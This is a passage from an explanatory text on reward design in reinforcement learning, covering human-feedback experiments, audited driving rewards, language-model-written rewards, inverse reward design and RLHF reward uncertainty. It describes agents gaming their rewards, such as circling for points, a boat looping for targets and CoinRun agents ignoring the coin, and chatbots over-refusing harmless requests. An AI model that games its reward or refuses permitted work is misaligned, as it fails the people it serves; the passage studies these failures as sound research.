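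With $\gamma = 0.9$, circling earns about 4.7, so the agent never finishes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, circling earns 0.67, so the agent enters the goal. The agent's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.62. Even if the trainer gives −0.5 for each step back, circling still earns 2.1 with $\gamma = 0.9$. A penalty of 1 would remove the incentive to circle, but trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone had called this the "positive circuits" problem in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

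Knox and Stone tested this with people who taught a simulated robot to reach a goal at least 19 steps away on a grid of 30 squares. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, without being told these values. The robot recalculated its plan for the whole grid about 40 times per step, so any failure had to come from what it was maximising and not from poor planning. Performance was best at low discount factors and fell sharply as they approached 1. At high discount factors, the robots that succeeded were those whose trainers gave the most negative reward. Knox and Stone report that 86.6% of the trainers created positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that earn more positive than negative reward.

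A discount factor of 0 avoids the circuits because a step back always earns less than a step forward. But the trainer then has to micromanage. Her rewards teach the agent to follow a particular route rather than to reach the destination, so if something blocks the route, the agent has no reason to look for another. It also can't find a better route than the one she has in mind.

Knox and Stone also tried sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and continuing to count its rewards, which solved the problem. In the corridor, entering the goal now leads to another walk that earns 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is worth 10, more than the 4.7 for circling. In the experiment, performance was generally high at every discount factor below 1. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 also learned more about where the goal was, which made them more robust to changes in the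 grid. But performance fell when the robot mostly updated its estimates for nearby squares, as agents usually must in environments too large to plan over completely.

### The same step, praised and punished

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same reward throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels such as scolding, a mild shock,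 praise and treats.

| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the first step of round three | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (walked through the green squares) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (took the safe detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to praise a dog that had improved and punish one that hadn't. A reward function that depends only on state and action can't produce both responses. Feedback varied a lot within each group. The researchers had also told people how good their dog was, so the effect might be weaker when trainers have to work this out for themselves.

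MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's current policy. The regret model instead compares behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the first, the second gets feedback of about +1. Once the learner nearly always takes the third, the second gets about −1 and the third about 0. A trainer who follows this pattern stops praising an action once the learner has adopted it.

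The researchers built this into an algorithm called COACH, in which positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. They used it to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They also report a case in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour because the feedback tapered off. COACH relies on the trainer to judge the robot's current policy by watching it, so a trainer who overestimates the robot may punish progress.

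### Rewards as messages

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people design their feedback for a reward-maximising learner. In their example, an owner gives her dog Fido a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he learns to go into the house. If he just wants as many biscuits as possible, he walks back and forth on the path to get more and never enters the house.

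In the first experiment, 39 participants rated every possible move on a grid of nine squares, with a different dog making each move. The path to the house ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were a garden the dogs were supposed to avoid. A dog could walk up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. Four of these six moves are correct, so even a trainer who punishes wrong moves as strongly as she rewards correct ones gives a dog a net reward for each loop. On a scale from −1 for a shock to 1 for treats, the participants' feedback for the loop added up to 1.20 on average.

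Perhaps the participants thought that a scolding hurts more than these numbers reflect. The researchers therefore asked whether a dog would prefer sequences such as two scoldings and three praises to getting nothing. They then counted only loops through the garden whose overall feedback a participant had judged preferable to nothing. By this measure, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one loop that rewarded the dog for going round. The result was almost the same when another 80 people gave either only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit (36 of 40), or only verbal feedback (35 of 40).

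These participants never saw a dog exploit their rewards. In later experiments, people trained either a dog that improved over time or learning algorithms, some of which did maximise reward. Ho and colleagues report that these people showed the same strong bias towards using rewards as signals.

A learner that expects signals can infer which policy $\pi^*$ the trainer wants. After a history $h$ of states $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$, it calculates

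$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

This learner starts with a probability for each policy the trainer might want, then raises the probability of those that would explain her feedback. It has no reason to repeat a loop of rewarded actions, because it isn't trying to accumulate reward. But if the trainer rewards it only when it reaches the house, it learns very little about the route, whereas a reward-maximising learner could work the route out.

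The learner also has to know how the trainer uses rewards and punishments. Only 15 of the 39 participants clearly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither hypothesis had predicted. A learner that treated each of their rewards as a judgment of a single move would conclude that walking away from the house was right.

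Of the 39 participants, 36 created such loops. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would do so is about 79% to 98%, so the small sample is enough to show that the habit is common. An experiment in a nine-square garden can't show how large the resulting errors would be in a long task, or whether training and practice would change the habit.

### Reward functions that experts write

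A designer who writes a reward function has time to add up the rewards for different behaviours before training starts. Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* summarise a 2023 audit, by Knox and four colleagues, of published reward functions for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers and could apply a simple test to the reward functions from nine. The test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The car that crashed scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

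In Knox's illustration, the driver gets 1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0. Looking at the crash penalty alone would not show that the reward function scores a drive with a crash above staying parked.

A second test asks how much risk the reward tolerates. One of the rewards that passed the first test, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. If we ignore the small time penalty, crossing with a probability $p$ of success is as good as waiting when

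$$p - 10(1-p) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{10}{11}$$

The reward therefore favours crossing even if almost one attempt in eleven ends in a collision. Knox converts such break-even points into kilometres per collision, which designers can compare with the records of human drivers, including drunk drivers.

Nine rewards are a small sample, so even if they had been drawn at random, the true share that fails the first test could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. A reward that fails the test gives the wrong answer whenever training produces a car that can't reliably arrive, and designers can correct the mistake without training anything. A car trained on such a reward won't necessarily crash, since a safe arrival may still earn the most.

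At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, which means their rewards mixed the goal with hints about how to reach it, such as staying near the centre of the lane. The auditors examined eight of these papers in detail, and none separated the hints from the goal or used a recognised method, such as a potential function, to keep the hints harmless. Hints can lead an agent away from the goal. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a boat-racing agent, trained by Clark and colleagues, that was supposed to reach the finish but earned more by hitting special targets along the track, so it looped around to hit targets instead of completing the race. Knox advises designers to write a reward that measures only outcomes and to keep any hints in a separate function.

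Designers usually find their rewards by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the numbers. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. Serena Booth, Knox and others studied the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Experts wrote rewards for a small simulated world in which an agent has to find both food and water. According to Knox's summary, 68% of them overfitted their reward, meaning they tuned it to the conditions in which they happened to test it. One participant tried a reward that gave an average score of 138,092 with a standard learning algorithm, but finally chose another that gave a score of 1,031 with the same algorithm.

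For 53% of the experts, even the optimal policy for their reward did badly when food and water were 15 steps apart instead of 5, so better training alone would not have solved the problem. Most of these experts (83%) had simply ranked the agent's possible conditions by how desirable they were. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent that stays by the water can collect 0.3 at every step while it goes hungry. If it sets off for distant food, it risks −1 at every step once it gets thirsty, so a longer walk makes staying by the water more attractive. These designers rewarded the agent for being in a good position, as in the bread-baking example, where a reward for kneading could keep the robot from ever serving bread.

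About half of the experts wrote rewards that failed to express the task. Researchers could detect this because the world was small enough for them to work out the best policy under each reward. Such errors would be harder to find in a larger world, though experts may take more care over a real product than in a study.

### Rewards that language models write

Engineers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards in Python for agents in small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table gives the share of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

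| Task | No extra reward | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first attempts often contained the same mistake that people make. One reward function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes. Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as mixed-up action codes.

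When revising its code, the language model received the earlier version, the results of a short training run and warnings about likely faults. One warning appeared if the average reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. A model that received only the results reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. A fixed list of common faults, without warnings about the particular run, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, so the list seems to account for much of the improvement. In a stricter comparison, three language models received the same list and a full description of the environment from the start. Revision then had no statistically significant effect for any of the three models on either task, after correction for multiple tests.

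The warning rule depends on a separate record of whether the agent succeeded. For many aims there is no such record, but people may still be able to rank whole trajectories. In 2025 Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function reproduces such a ranking. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

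The score is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a person ranks a safe arrival first, a parked car second and a crash third, while the reward ranks the crash second and the parked car third. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used this measure in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They had Gemini 3 design rewards for simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. In one method, the model wrote the reward directly from a description of the aims. In the other, it first chose a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. It then compared pairs of imagined outcomes, and an algorithm found feature weights that fitted its choices.

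For an insulin task that put health risks first, direct writing scored 0.27 from a realistic description of the aims and only 0.21 from a very detailed one that another model had written from the correct reward's code. Comparisons based on the same descriptions scored 0.85 and 0.84. When the only aim was a high average traffic speed, direct writing did about as well as comparisons (0.94 and 1.00). But when the traffic task combined speed with safe distances, both methods did badly even with the detailed description (0.17 and 0.20).

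These scores are averages over three runs, and the correct rankings came from reward functions that earlier researchers had written, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a study with human experts is still needed. Some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, and it isn't clear whether people can choose sensibly between them.

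## Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence

A reward that a designer has adjusted by trial and error is good evidence of what she wants in the conditions where she tested it, but says little about what she wants in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on this observation. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

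"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for Rob, a robot that has to reach a target outdoors. She expects grass and dirt, so she rewards quick arrival and penalises driving on grass. Rob then comes across lava. A robot that maximises her reward literally may drive straight into it. A person with the same instructions would stop, because Alice obviously didn't have lava in mind when she wrote them.

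People interpret language this way all the time. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Ho and colleagues' learner interpreted each instance of praise or scolding in a similar way, and inverse reward design does the same with a whole reward function.

### Working back from the reward to the intention

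Satinder Singh and others formulated the reward design problem in 2010. It consists of the intended reward, a model of the environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy. The designer looks for the proxy that makes the agent earn the most intended reward. Singh and others were interested in agents with limited abilities, which can do better with a reward that differs from the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer has limited abilities. In their inverse problem, the agent knows the proxy, the training environment and the behaviour the proxy produces there, and must infer the intended reward.

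To connect the two rewards, they assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the more intended reward its behaviour earns in the training environment. They also assume that every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. Write $w^*$ for the intended weights, $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights and $\phi(\tilde w)$ for the average feature counts that the proxy produces in training. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is then

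$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ stands for a more skilful designer, and with $\beta = 0$ she picks proxies at random. The robot starts with a prior probability $P(w)$ for each set of weights she might intend and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w) \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\phi(v)\big)\,dv$$

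The integral runs over every proxy $v$ that the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with four steps, two of them on grass, and one with six steps, all on dirt. Each step subtracts 1 from the score. Alice gives grass a weight of −3, so the grass route scores −10 and the robot takes the dirt route, which scores −6. To keep the sums short, suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and that the only other grass weight Alice could have chosen was 0, which would have sent the robot across the grass. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to three possible intended weights for grass.

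| Intended grass weight | Intended return, grass route | Intended return, dirt route | Chance that Alice writes −3 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 5.7% |
| −3 | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 46.7% |
| −10 | −24 | −6 | 1.00 | 47.6% |

The robot can nearly rule out that grass is harmless. But it doesn't treat the −3 that Alice wrote as special, and −10 fits slightly better. Her reward shows only that grass is bad enough to justify a two-step detour, which is true of any weight below −1.

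The dirt route earns −6 whatever the grass weight is, so the numerator is the same in all three rows and only the constant $Z(w)$ differs. Dividing by $Z(w)$ compares the behaviour that Alice got with the behaviour she could have got from another proxy. In a realistic problem, $Z(w)$ is very hard to calculate, because the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for every possible proxy. Four weights with 20 possible values each already give 160,000 proxies.

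Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies and adds up their terms, along with the term for the candidate $w$ itself, which they found to help. The other replaces the proxies with all possible trajectories $\xi$:

$$Z(w) \approx \left(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. The more it trusts her skill, the larger $\beta$ is. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of Alice's choice if grass were harmless falls from 0.12 to 0.12², or about 0.014.

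### Lava and the worst case

Now suppose the robot considers lava weights of 0, −10 and +10, again with equal probabilities. Neither training route crosses lava, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor $Z(w)$. All three values fit Alice's reward equally well, and each keeps its probability of one third. After deployment, the robot must choose between a four-step path that crosses two lava cells and a seven-step path around them.

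| Lava weight | Four steps, two on lava | Seven steps, no lava |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| −10 | −24 | −7 |
| +10 | 16 | −7 |
| Average | −4 | −7 |
| Worst case | −24 | −7 |

A robot that maximises its expected return crosses the lava. With linear rewards, averaging over the candidates amounts to using the average lava weight, which is 0, so the robot behaves just as if it had taken Alice's omission literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the trajectory with the best worst case, over a sample of weights drawn from the updated probabilities:

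$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\; \min_{w}\; w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

This robot takes the detour. It would also take the detour if the unfamiliar cells were full of gold, because it has no evidence about gold either and would fill in the same table. If the true weight is +10, it gets −7 instead of 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, using a giant pot of gold as their example, and expect that robots will have to ask their designers about unfamiliar things.

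"Inverse Reward Design" compares two versions of the worst case. The formula picks one set of weights for the whole path, while the stricter version picks the worst weights at every step. Suppose the sample contains one reward that penalises lava by 10 and ignores swamp, and another that penalises swamp by 10 and ignores lava. A path with one cell of each loses 10 under the formula but 20 under the stricter version. The stricter version was much more robust in a preliminary test. A small sample may not contain a single reward that penalises every unfamiliar terrain, but the stricter version only needs each terrain to be penalised by at least one reward.

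Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot's software records the number of lava cells on a path minus two. The recorded value is then 0 for the short path and −2 for the detour.

| Lava weight | Four steps, two on lava | Seven steps, no lava |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
| −10 | −4 | 13 |
| +10 | −4 | −27 |
| Worst case | −4 | −27 |

In each row, the candidate reward still scores the same path higher by the same amount, but the worst-case rule now sends the robot into the lava. The rule favours whichever option happens to score zero, because that score is the same under every candidate. Maximising expected reward avoids this problem, since shifting a feature by a constant changes the average return of both paths equally.

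Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the robot's initial state counts as zero, the robot tends to stay put when the candidate rewards disagree. If the average features from training count as zero, it tries to reproduce what it encountered in training. This choice restores the first lava table, because training contained no lava. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward. The training average worked best in their preliminary test, but they suspect this was because the test maps closely resembled the training map, and that the right choice depends on the situation.

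Doing nothing is a good default only where it is safe. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent for a company that runs an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, people go on managing the grid as they do today. A self-driving car on a motorway cannot safely do nothing.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The robot had to reach the target in every condition, and the researchers recorded the share of runs in which it entered a lava cell.

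| Condition | What the robot's reward was based on | What went wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer had never considered the lava weight |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agreed throughout training | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | A predictor fitted to grass, dirt and target gave lava an arbitrary reward |
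| Classifier | The output of a classifier for grass, dirt and target | The classifier had to label lava as one of the three |

In the reward hacking condition, Alice's reward might rely on the second sensor, which gives the same reading for lava as for the target. A robot that took this reward literally would head for a lava cell if the lava were closer than the real target. But a reward that relies on the first sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so inverse reward design assigns both rewards the same probability. The worst-case rule then favours the target on which both sensors agree.

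The two conditions without a lava indicator are more realistic. For the raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. None of the 50 numbers was labelled as lava, but lava produced unusual combinations of them, and rewards that gave the same values for the familiar terrains could differ on these combinations.

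Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than literal robots, with either approximation of $Z(w)$. Results were about as good with raw observations as with ready-made indicators. All methods did worse with the classifier. For the literal robot, there was a good chance that the classifier would mistake at least one lava cell for the target. For inverse reward design, the inference was harder. It had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which aren't a linear function of those numbers. Only then could it work out which other rewards also matched the behaviour.

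These results show that the method can detect a danger for which nobody built a sensor. However, the designers were simulated, and the score depends only on avoiding lava. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, so the score doesn't show how much caution hurt the robots' performance on the task.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to avoid everything unfamiliar. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot chooses small sets of reward functions and asks the designer which is best. In the paper's example, Alice sets up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. During testing, she penalises price and layovers until the assistant picks the best flight, a nonstop one for 7 dollars. She never notices that she forgot to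 penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picks one.

Inverse reward design can't infer Alice's dislike of overnight flights from this reward, which shows only that the 7-dollar flight was the best one available. So the assistant offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. One would lead to an overnight flight for 6 dollars, and the other to a daytime flight for 8 dollars. Neither is the flight she wants, but she prefers the second. If the flights are otherwise alike, her answer shows that she would pay at least 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than a single best choice. Picking the best of five rewards has only five possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 rankings.

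The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w^*}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w^*)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. The second rules out questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the designer herself would find it hard to choose.

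Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping, using 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. Each run had 20 questions, and the researchers measured regret in 100 new environments. Choosing from the full set of rewards, as in the original method, worked best for the first question. After about five questions, small sets did better, even randomly picked ones, and actively chosen sets did better still. A computer program answered all the questions, so the experiments don't show how well people can compare reward functions. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never occurs in the training environment, so it would have helped Alice with overnight flights, which were on offer during testing, but not with lava.

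Adding environments is another way to get more evidence, but finding one reward that works in all of them can be frustrating, since a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment. Their method treats each reward $\tilde w_i$ as evidence only about its own environment $M_i$ and multiplies the likelihoods:

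$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^N P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Suppose Alice gives grass a weight of −3 on the earlier training map, where the robot then makes a two-step detour. On a second map, a detour around a single grass cell would take six extra steps, and she gives grass a weight of −0.5, so the robot crosses it. The detour shows that grass is worse than −1, and the crossing shows that it is better than −6. Although Alice's two weights contradict each other, any weight between −6 and −1 explains both paths.

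Ratner and colleagues tried this with 30 people who designed a separate reward for each of five grid maps, and 60 who did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. All of them also designed a single reward for all the environments. On average, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In follow-up studies with a wider range of grid maps, the advantages shrank to 25.7% and 43.6%. Separate design helped most when each map contained some but not all of the relevant terrains. If every map contains all of them, the designer has to balance them all at once even when working on one map.

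The study also tested inverse reward design on rewards that people wrote, which is rarely done. When the researchers applied its inference to the single rewards, regret in new environments fell, though not as far as with separate rewards. Here the robot planned with the average inferred weights, so the inference can help even when the robot doesn't plan for the worst case. But participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that produced it, whereas real designers also have to decide what good behaviour looks like.

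In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses the environments. After each version of the reward, it searches a large collection for the environment in which the designer's next revision should be most informative. He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, using a six-feature reward. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than picking environments at random or those with the most obstacles and cars close by. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

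They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution and counted violations such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the software's suggestions led to the fewest violations. In some of the suggested environments, the car broke no rules but narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations would have missed these cases, but the experts rated them among the clearest failures.

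This could solve the lava problem if the collection of environments includes lava. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the collection covers everything the robot might meet, and that obtaining realistic collections remains an open problem. Their software can show a designer a situation she forgot, but only if someone else included it when building the simulator.

### Uncertain rewards for language models

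Engineers who train chatbots face a version of the lava problem when a reward model gives a high score to a kind of answer that it has hardly seen. One common remedy is to train several reward models and lower the score of answers on which they disagree. In 2024 Coste and others compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are limits or approximations of a single formula:

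$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

The expectation is over the possible rewards $r$ for an answer. Hahami and colleagues set $\lambda$ equal to the strength of the usual RLHF penalty for straying from the reference model, though they note that the two can differ. The formula approaches the average reward as $\lambda$ grows and the worst case as $\lambda$ approaches 0. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$.

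The formula can also express degrees of caution between the two extremes in the lava example. The short path can return −24, −4 or 16, while the detour always returns −7.

| $\lambda$ | Score of the lava path | Bell-curve approximation | Choice under the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.3 | −5.3 | Cross the lava |
| 10 | −14.4 | −17.3 | Take the detour |
| 1 | −22.9 | −137.3 | Take the detour |

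The robot starts to avoid the lava once $\lambda$ drops below about 44. In the last row, the approximation gives a score far below −24, the worst return any candidate allows. Hahami and colleagues warn of this problem but still recommend the approximation as a default for small groups of reward models, where the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five models, even the variance is uncertain by about 71%.

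A second derivation in the paper gives the same formula with both minus signs removed, which raises the score of uncertain answers. With $\lambda = 10$, the lava path would score 6.4. The mathematics alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the pessimistic version, which Hahami and colleagues choose because they want to prevent reward hacking. The paper contains no experiments, but it cites findings by Eisenstein and others that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging if the reward models are too few or too similar, and that reward models can share the same faults.

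Shared faults are a serious problem because a group of reward models shows uncertainty only where its members disagree. Five networks trained on the same comparisons might all extend the same mistaken pattern to an unfamiliar answer and agree on a high score. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the robot is unsure about lava because it can calculate that no training route touched lava. Hahami and colleagues list newer approaches, including one from 2025 that fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic and one from 2026 that passes uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge, much as an uncertain robot might ask its designer.

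Researchers have also tried to recover the reward that a trained chatbot already follows. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after RLHF. If training found the best balance of reward and penalty, then the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. Suppose a model used to give a long answer and a short one equally often, and now gives the long one nine times as often. The long answer's reward must then be higher by $\lambda \ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. To estimate such differences, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the one answer from the trained model among several from the original model.

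They tested this on chatbots trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and the known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two ranked 84% to 88% of answer pairs the same way. New chatbots trained on the recovered rewards were almost as good as the originals, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

The next step is to break the recovered reward down into features that people can interpret. In a chatbot that had learned to write overlong answers, 22 features stood out, including features for repetition and needless caveats. Penalising such features cut a cautious chatbot's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The chatbot also refused slightly more harmful requests.

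This method recovers the proxy reward from behaviour, whereas inverse reward design starts from the proxy to infer the intention behind it. The recovered reward can show that training favoured long answers, but not whether anyone wanted them. That information comes from roughly 100 to 500 answers that people have already identified as reward hacking, so the method is of limited use for kinds of hacking nobody has anticipated. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour.

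### Assumptions behind the inference

Inverse reward design needs a set of candidate rewards that includes the intended one, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that linear rewards would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its colour. If it measured only redness, and dirt fell between grass and lava, no linear function could rank dirt above both, so the robot could never represent what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues found that this kind of error can be hard to notice. When the intended reward included interactions between features but the robot assumed a linear reward, the robot became very confident but did badly in new environments. With the right set of candidates, it could infer the more complex reward even though its questions used only linear rewards.

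The prior also determines how cautious the robot is. In the lava example, it takes the detour only if the prior includes a lava weight below −1.5. If the lowest weight is −1, the worst case for the short path is −6, and the robot crosses. If the lowest weight is −1,000, the robot will walk up to 2,003 steps to avoid two unfamiliar cells, even if they contain only gravel. Alice didn't think about lava when she wrote her reward, so it can't settle which prior is right. Interpreting her reward better can stop the robot from assuming too much, but its beliefs about lava have to come from another source.

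The robot also has to know where the designer tested her reward. Suppose it wrongly believes that Alice's training map offered the same choice between two lava cells and a detour. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so it would have sent the robot across. A designer who thought each lava cell deserved a penalty of 10 would almost never write that reward. The chance is about 4 in 100 million if $\beta = 1$ and the only other reward she could have written would have produced the detour. The robot would therefore conclude that lava is almost certainly not dangerous. An engineer can supply the training map for a robot on a grid, but it is much harder to say which situations the many people who compare a chatbot's answers had in mind.

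Finally, the method assumes that designers' mistakes are independent and that serious ones are rare. It can handle some common mistakes in written rewards, such as scoring a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. It ignores this ranking if the best policy in training is to arrive safely, because its only evidence is the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. But it doesn't protect against bad behaviour that the designer fails to notice in training. If a robot hides dirt where she doesn't look and she keeps the reward, the method treats this as evidence that she wants dirt to be hidden.

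Repeated mistakes are especially misleading when the robot multiplies evidence from several environments as if the mistakes were independent. In the grass example, a designer who didn't mind grass would have a 12% chance of writing the reward that avoids it. If she wrote five such rewards for five similar maps, the robot would calculate the chance of five independent mistakes as about 1 in 40,000. But if all five came from one misunderstanding, such as a belief that the robot's wheels slip on grass, the chance would still be 12%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors and studies with human designers as future work.

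## Experiments with small agents trained on ambiguous rewards

Even when a designer has found the intended reward, the agent can learn to pursue a different goal, like the robot that bins the birthday cake. Researchers have produced this failure on purpose in games and mazes. The reward is correct in every training episode, but the agent can earn it equally well by pursuing either of two goals. Researchers then test the agent in a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

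### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and mostly ignored the coin.

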